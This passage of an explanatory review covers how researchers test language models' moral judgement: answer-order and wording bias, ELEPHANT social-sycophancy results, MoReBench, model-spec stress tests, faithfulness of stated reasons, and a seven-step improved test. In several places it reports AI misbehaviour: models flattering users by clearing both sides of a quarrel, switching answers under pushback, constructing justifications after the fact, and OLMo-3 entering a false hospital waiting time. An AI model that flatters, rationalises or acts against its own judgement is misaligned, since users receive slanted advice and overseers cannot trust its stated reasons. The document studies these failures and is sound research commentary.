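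Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the list of answers. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for whichever answer came last accounted for −0.21. This suggests that at least part of the model's apparent preference for inaction in OMIT may be a preference for the word "no".

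GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost free of bias on these questions, with a pull of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42. Opposite tendencies can cancel out in an ordinary yes-or-no test, so a pull near zero doesn't prove that a model is unbiased.

Reasoning reduced some of these biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's pull 0.70 closer to zero, and at higher reasoning settings Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of the answers' order but left the effect of the words in place. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model did not strongly favor either answer, so a test full of easy cases would hide them.

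The best remedy was to let the models answer in their own words. Huang named the two courses of action, asked for a decision and had two other models classify the replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies, far more than the people who extracted verdicts from general advice in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. The decisions also had a median correlation of 0.87 with separate numerical ratings of the same actions. This remedy is easy to adopt, but the 20 dilemmas were well known, so the models may have seen them in training.

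### Taking the writer's side

A verdict can also depend on who is asking. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark for flattery that involves no factual error. It defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's self-image more than the situation warrants. One test used forum posts whose top comment blamed the writer. Eight models said the writer was not at fault in 42% of these posts on average, with a range from 18% to 65%. In one post, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

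The top comment doesn't always give the right verdict, so a later version of ELEPHANT also checks for consistency by presenting the same conflict from each side and counting how often a model finds the narrator not at fault both times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, citing this work, report that this happens in nearly half of cases.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated this test on 1,000 pairs with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested each model through both its public chat website and its API, which software developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43.0% on the website. ChatGPT's rate was instead 24.2 percentage points higher on the website. Models may therefore behave quite differently in published tests than they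 do when the public uses them.

Klem and Peters also ran the website test three times, and 91.4% of the pairs got the same classification each time, so random variation explains little of the result.

The test probably overstates the inconsistency, however, because the models could answer only that the narrator was or was not at fault. A verdict that nobody was at fault would consistently clear both narrators, but the test would count it as sycophancy. Allowing "no one is at fault" as an answer would show how often this happens.

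### Arguing back

People often argue with verdicts they dislike. Klem and Peters cite SycEval, an earlier benchmark in which models switched from their first answer to the user's 58.2% of the time. But SycEval mainly concerns factual questions, where one can check whether the switch was a mistake. Models also revise moral verdicts when they discuss them with other models, and some do so far more often than others.

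Lee and colleagues tested a milder form of counterargument, in which the model argues against itself. They tried four prompts on the eight models in their main experiment. The table shows the averages across models.

| Prompt | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
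| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

The two prompts that required an early answer made the models less consistent on average. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may first recommend inaction in a hard case and then rationalise that answer. The step-by-step prompt worked best, but part of its success came from models switching from recommending inaction in both versions to recommending action in both, which is no more consistent.

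A one-sentence argument for the opposite verdict is a weak test of how a model handles a serious objection. A better test would include objections of different quality. Suppose a model advises Ruth to warn Helen. One user replies "Are you sure?", which gives no reason to change the verdict. Another says that Paul would be upset, which the model should already have considered. A third points out that Helen can leave the lease after a month at no cost, a new fact that removes most of the danger. A good adviser would change the verdict only for the third user. If the test used a single flip rate for all three, a model would score better by ignoring the new fact.

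### How stable are people?

People's verdicts are not perfectly stable either. In a 2015 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers trolley problems and a choice between public health programmes, worded in terms of either lives saved or deaths. The order and wording of the cases affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as those of other academics, even when the researchers made the philosophers wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case.

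Repeat tests keep the question the same, so they measure something different from tests that change it. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to rate the same acts in sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart, and tried to explain why some ratings changed. Such results are hard to compare with three runs of a language model. People may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which makes them look more stable. They may also have thought about the case during the week and changed their minds for a good reason. A model that starts a new conversation normally doesn't remember its earlier answers and hasn't thought about the case in between.

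Given these human results, it is unreasonable to demand perfect stability from a model, but not every instability is excusable. Most models were biased toward the word "no", for example, while the people in Cheung's studies were not. To compare overall stability fairly, researchers would have to give people the rewritten forum posts and calculate their flip rates in the same way.

A model's bias can also affect many more people than a philosopher's, which reaches a few students and readers. If millions of people ask the same model about their quarrels, its bias can affect all of their answers, whereas the biases of many separate advisers may partly cancel out.

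### Which changes should alter a verdict?

A changed verdict counts against a model only if the edit to the dilemma that caused it was morally irrelevant. The weather, the labels on the options and their order are irrelevant to almost any dilemma, but other edits can add relevant information. Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025), in *Can We Trust Them?*, altered 70 dilemmas and found that 24 older models changed 23.6% of their answers on average. But one of the alterations added that a company had consulted fair-trade organisations and consumer groups before it decided. That could reasonably affect a verdict on the company, so the 23.6% may overstate how unreliable the models were.

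Some of the sentences that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added raise the same difficulty. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the writer's behaviour, and a sensible reader would take it into account. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is weaker evidence, since the reader doesn't know what those people heard. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that it may be reasonable for a model to change its verdict after such sentences.

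Changing what happens by default can matter too. Many deontologists think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone might hold that Ruth shouldn't break her promise by sending the email but has no duty to cancel one that is already on its way. That position is at least defensible, although it produces the pattern that OMIT counts as bias.

A change of narrator is the hardest case. People choose what to mention when they describe their own quarrels, and a careful reader allows for this. If Ruth writes "I had no way of reaching Paul", the reader may wonder whether she tried, but has less reason to doubt the same claim in a neutral report. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the narrator can subtly affect how responsible someone seems and what they appear to have intended.

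However, trust in the narrator doesn't explain their results very well. If the models believed the writer's account more readily in the third person, they should have blamed the other party more often. Instead, they blamed the other party less often and moved towards blaming everyone or no one. Researchers could test the explanation by adding a sentence to every version saying that both parties accept the facts as described. If the verdicts still changed with the narrator, distrust of the writer could not be the reason.

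Researchers could also settle what counts as irrelevant before they run a test. They could show two versions of a dilemma to people who don't know how the models answered, and ask whether the difference should affect the verdict. If nearly everyone says no, a model's changing its verdict between the versions would be good evidence of unreliability. If people disagree, as they might about the email that is already on its way, a changed verdict shows only that the model treats the difference as relevant, as some of those people do.

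## What do dilemma tests measure, and what do they miss?

Stable verdicts can still be wrong, so researchers usually compare a model's verdicts with people's opinions about the same cases. The best-known collection comes from the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. By 2018 it had recorded nearly 40 million choices between two outcomes, such as hitting a group of pedestrians or swerving and killing the passengers. People around the world tended to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

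### What trolley problems are for

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that using such data as a benchmark for ethics is a category mistake. A benchmark is a set of examples with a scoring method, such as labelled photographs and the percentage a program labels correctly. According to LaCroix, one of the survey's creators said its purpose was only to describe people's preferences. But a month after the results came out, three of the creators joined a proposal to automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes. A program does well by that standard if it chooses as most people do, so its score measures agreement with a survey.

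Philosophers originally designed trolley problems to work out what explains people's moral judgments. Philippa Foot introduced the first one in 1967, in an article about abortion, because people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys than about abortion. Most people accept diverting a trolley from five people towards one, but reject pushing a man in front of it to save the same five. Since the outcomes are identical, something else must explain the different reactions. Foot's explanation was that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them.

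According to LaCroix, the conclusion to draw from these cases is that if your intuitions about them are roughly of a certain kind, then a particular principle explains those intuitions. This does not establish what a car should do. In his view, dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, so no answer to one can validate a machine.

The mistake could have practical consequences if a company called its car ethical because of a high score. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in the street. A perfect score on the Moral Machine would not have prevented her death, because the software kept changing how it classified her and made no allowance for jaywalkers.

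Someone who doesn't believe in objective moral facts may object that public opinion is the closest thing to a standard anyone will find. LaCroix grants this, but replies that researchers often present their results as measurements of ethics when they have measured opinion. He accepts indirect measures if they really represent the target and researchers know what they are measuring. On those terms, a carmaker could use the Moral Machine to predict which decisions the public would resent. LaCroix also accepts that dilemmas could validate a machine if somebody had already established the correct moral theory, which would supply the answers.

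The best reply is that researchers can use dilemmas on machines the way Foot used them on people. She compared cases that differed in one respect and asked what the difference explained. A researcher can raise Helen's possible loss step by step and see when a model stops advising Ruth to keep her promise. This shows which features affect the model's verdicts without anyone having to mark either verdict as correct. Many test cases, such as Paul's blackouts, also aren't dilemmas in LaCroix's sense, because nearly everyone agrees about them. His objection is therefore strong against tests that score contested verdicts by majority opinion, but much weaker against other uses of dilemmas.

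### What 69 evaluations tested

Tests of the kind LaCroix criticises are still common. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers published from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models.

| What the evaluation does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of cases | 96% |
| Compares verdicts with a supposed right answer | 75% |
| Asks the model for reasons | 48% |
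| Tests consistency | 41% |
| Assesses the quality of the reasoning | 39% |
| Asks whether a verdict is reasonable | 15% |
| Tests whether the model knows when it needs more information | 4% |

Later models may have memorised a fixed set of cases. A more basic fault is that almost every paper gives the model a story with the irrelevant facts already removed. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. Every sentence matters in the usual version of Ruth's case, but a real Ruth would hear about the lease in between complaints about the oven and a discussion of holiday dates.

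Snoswell and colleagues want tests to measure whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it gives adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and it makes only understandable mistakes. The 15% in the table may be too high, because they later say in the same paper that the first requirement, on the range of verdicts, has not been addressed.

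An answer key based on the majority also hides how many people disagreed. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the distributions of people's and models' verdicts on 1,618 quarrels from the forum "Am I the Asshole", asking ten older models for as many verdicts on each quarrel as people had given. Where people were almost evenly split, the share of verdicts approving of the behaviour differed by about 34 percentage points between GPT models and people. If 55 people in 100 thought Ruth should warn Helen, a model with that gap might recommend the warning 89 times in 100, and a test based on the majority verdict would score it as near-perfect.

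Instead of reproducing the split, it would be better for a model to give Ruth the same answer each time and mention that many people disagree. If it advised the warning 55% of the time and silence 45% of the time, at random, it would match people exactly, but the advice Ruth got would depend on luck. The models' explanations could use more variety, however. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. One adviser will draw on fewer values than a crowd, but Ruth might never hear about a consideration that a friend would have raised.

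### Grading the reasons

A test can grade the reasoning instead of the verdict. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, had 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy write criteria for 1,000 cases. Each case has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed every list. The weights run from −3, for something critically detrimental, to +3, for something critically important. A short list for Ruth's case, with invented criteria, might look like this:

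| Criterion | Weight | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the lease could ruin Helen | +3 | Meets it |
| Recognises that Ruth gave Paul her word | +3 | Meets it |
| Explains how the size of Helen's loss affects the promise | +2 | Misses it |
| Suggests that Paul tell Helen himself | +2 | Meets it |
| Advises Ruth to forge a letter from the landlord | −3 | Avoids it |

An answer satisfies a criterion with a negative weight by avoiding what it describes. The score is

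score = 100 × weight of the satisfied criteria ÷ weight of all the criteria

with the minus signs ignored. This answer therefore gets 100 × (3 + 3 + 2 + 3) ÷ 13 = 85, whether it ends by recommending silence or the warning. (The formula printed in the paper doesn't fit its own description of the scale, so this version follows the description.)

Chiu and colleagues checked whether the lists favoured one conclusion by having experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. The lists also distinguished good arguments from deliberately poor ones. These results are encouraging, but 30 cases are too few to rule out a small bias.

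They then graded the reasoning traces of 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying what matters and 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (These averages come from the models' individual results. The paper's text gives lower averages.) Scores barely correlated with results on mathematics, programming or general reasoning tests.

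Differences in how much text there was to grade may explain part of these results, so they may not show that moral reasoning is a separate skill. Companies with closed models usually publish only a summary of the reasoning trace, which could omit steps the model took, whereas the full traces of open models are available. The open Qwen3 models scored highest on weighing considerations, at about 65%, and the Gemini models scored lowest, at 27% to 33%. Smaller models also beat larger ones in several families, possibly because they spelled out more of their reasoning.

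A stricter version of the score corrects for length by dividing a model's average points by its average length in thousands of characters. A model that averages 30 points in 500 characters then ties with one that averages 60 points in 1,000. This discourages padding, but it assumes, for no particular reason, that twice as much text should earn twice as many points.

The criteria also can't show whether a consideration affected the verdict or only appeared in the text. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in the *Nature* paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory evaluations to distinguish moral competence from good performance.

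In Ruth's case, an adversarial test might check whether the model gives a good answer for the wrong reason. A researcher could write a story full of phrases about secrets and betrayal in which Ruth never promised anything, and see whether the model still told her to keep her word. A confirmatory test might check whether the model becomes readier to recommend the warning as Helen's possible loss grows. Haas and colleagues also stress that moral decisions depend on context, and that a model used worldwide needs a standard that allows for different moral views. UAB's account of the paper cites allocating organ transplants as a decision for which people would need such evidence first. Researchers still have to collect most of the evidence the roadmap describes.

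### Using dilemmas to test the rules

A dilemma can also reveal a fault in the instructions a model is supposed to follow. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such faults in OpenAI's model specification, a public document on how its models should behave. When principles conflict, the people and programs that rate a model's answers during training have to choose between them, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out.

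The method has four steps:

1. Language models write requests that set two values against each other, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.
2. Twelve models answer each request.
3. A language model scores how strongly each answer favours each value, from 0 to 6.
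4. For each value, a program calculates the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how spread out they are. The larger of the two figures is the disagreement.

Suppose five models advise the bakery's software assistant on whether to reveal Paul's plan, and their scores for confidentiality are 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is √(16 ÷ 5), or about 1.8. Zhang and colleagues counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

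They then had three of the twelve models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the specification. One of the five was o3, which therefore judged some of its own answers. By majority vote, all five answers failed or were doubtful in 0.7% of the requests with low disagreement and in 9.7% of those with the highest. Some of these failures came from contradictions in the specification. For example, one principle tells models to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. If a researcher requests such information, a model can breach the specification whether it answers or refuses.

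In other cases the rules were too loose. When a user asked how to make a gun from household items for self-defence, every model refused, but only some suggested safer means of protection. The judges passed all the answers, so the rules gave developers no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

Disagreement is a good guide to which requests a person should read first, but it doesn't prove that a rule is faulty. Even in the group with the most disagreement, at least one answer passed in about 90% of cases. The judges were also unreliable, since any two agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. One dispute was about a science curriculum for a family that wanted to avoid evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 identified nothing false in it, while Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the omission itself a breach of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take such disputes as a further sign that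 the rules are worded unclearly.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Grading a model's reasons measures the quality of its judgement only if those reasons affect its verdicts. None of the papers in Snoswell's survey tested whether they do.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons models gave before a decision with those they gave afterwards. They tested dozens of models, most from 2024 and early 2025, on 640 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight about consequences, such as saving the most lives, and eight about duties, such as treating everyone equally. The balance between the two runs from −1, if all the reasons are about duties, to +1, if all are about consequences.

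| Order | Balance of reasons | Saved the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then decision | +0.05 | 79% |
| Decision, then reasons | +0.23 | 64% |

The paper's abstract describes the reasoning before a decision as mainly about duties, but +0.05 is close to an even balance. The second row is odder, because models that decided first talked more about consequences but saved the larger group less often. These results are compatible because "the doctor will help more people in future" counts as a reason about consequences, and it can favour saving one doctor over five criminals. Samway and colleagues suspect that models that decide first rely on associations learned in training and then construct a justification.

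Across models, reasons given before the decision also predicted it better. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they are a better guide to how a model decides, because a general tendency to favour larger groups could produce both the talk about numbers and the choice. Asking for reasons first changed the decisions, but the extra text or the instruction to think step by step could have caused the change.

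In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied how reasons change within a single answer. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reasoned about everyday cases in four steps. For each step, a scoring model divided 100 points among five moral theories. The highest-scoring theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between steps and stayed the same throughout in fewer than one in five answers.

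This is weak evidence that the models pick whichever theory is convenient, because the points were spread almost evenly among the theories over a whole answer, so a small difference in scoring could change the leader. The third step also told the models to consider several perspectives, which may explain why all three turned towards utilitarianism there. Mixing theories can also be sensible. Ruth can take both her promise and Helen's savings into account without contradicting herself. In a separate experiment, forcing models to use one theory at every step lowered their agreement with the answer keys from 60.8% to 53.4%.

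Huang and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score of about 0.19 out of 1. It rates whether each shift between theories is justified, not whether the reasons produced the verdict. The score is doubtful even as a measure of justified shifts, because human annotators endorsed 94.4% of the shifts they checked. More usefully, the researchers found that persuasive messages changed the verdict in 88% of 60 answers whose leading theory changed at every step, compared with 68% of 60 answers whose leading theory stayed the same.

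A more direct test would remove the reason the model gave and check whether its verdict changes. Suppose a model tells Ruth to warn Helen because the lease would ruin Helen. The researcher starts a new conversation in which Helen can leave the lease at any time without penalty. If the model still recommends the warning just as firmly, Helen's ruin probably wasn't what decided the first verdict. There may have been a second sufficient reason, such as Helen's right to know her partner's plans, so the researcher should remove that too before concluding that the stated reason had no effect on the verdict.

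### From verdict to conduct

A model may also have good reasons for a verdict and then act against it, as OLMo-3 did when it entered the false waiting time for the hospital. Snoswell and colleagues call this kind of gap a "capability overhang", meaning that models' moral understanding is better than their behaviour. They see this as an opportunity because developers could use a model's judgement to train its conduct.

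The same problem affects research on people. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets gave people a choice between shocking one mouse and letting five others be shocked. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. People who only imagined the choice were about twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone as those who faced real mice. Participants' answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did, though they did predict some of what people felt and thought about the real decision.

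Changing a dilemma's setting can change how people respond to it, even when it stays hypothetical. Earlier experiments had found that judgements in a trolley problem depended on the role of the person who acts. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) found that this effect reversed in a problem with the same structure but a more familiar setting. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* found that people spent longer on dilemmas based on historic events than on trolley-type ones, and took them more seriously.

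These results don't transfer directly to language models, because a person in a laboratory can see the mouse, whereas a model receives text in both cases. For the model, the cases differ in its role, the tools it can use and the pressure in its instructions. About 41% of the cases in MoReBench concern an AI system that must make the decision itself, but the test still grades what the model writes about the decision. Anthropic's misconduct tests come closer to measuring behavior, because the model has tools and can act, though researchers learn less from a scenario once it is well known.

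### Turning a poor test into a better one

Suppose a researcher starts with this question: "Ruth promised to keep Paul's plan secret. Helen is about to sign a lease that may ruin her. Should Ruth warn Helen? (A) Yes. (B) No." The answer key says A, because 55% of people chose it. The researcher could improve the test in seven steps:

1. *Replace the answer key with a range.* The model may recommend the warning, silence or a talk with Paul, as long as it gives adequate reasons. It fails if it recommends something that hardly anyone would defend, such as forging a letter from the landlord.
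2. *Add cases with agreed answers.* The model should tell Ruth to keep quiet about the surprise party and to report the blackouts. If it gets these wrong, its answer about the lease hardly matters.
3. *Change one fact at a time.* In one version Helen can leave the lease for nothing, and in another Ruth's friends swap names. People who haven't seen the model's answers say in advance which changes should matter.
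4. *Hide the relevant facts.* The model reads a week of Ruth's messages, in which the lease comes up between a flour order and an argument about the oven. The researcher asks what Ruth should deal with first, without mentioning ethics.
5. *Leave something out.* The messages don't reveal whether Paul has made up his mind. A good adviser would ask.
6. *Grade the reasons, then test them.* People who disagree about the lease write the criteria together, and all answers have the same word limit. The researcher then removes the fact that the model treated as decisive and asks again in a new conversation.
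7. *Let the model act.* It becomes the bakery's assistant, with access to both partners' messages and an instruction to get the lease signed by five o'clock. It can send the lease, ask Paul for permission to speak, or advise Helen to confirm who will manage the shop before she signs.

The improved test takes more work, because people have to write the versions, agree on the range and read many of the answers. The researcher also needs many cases besides Ruth's, and has to keep some unpublished so that later models can't train on them. Adding the results of the seven steps into a single score would be a mistake, because a high mark for reasons could then hide a failure to act on them. For example, a model that would get full marks on the original question might advise Ruth in step 6 that Helen must hear about Paul's plan before she signs, but then in step 7 send Helen the lease at ten to five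 without saying who will run the shop.
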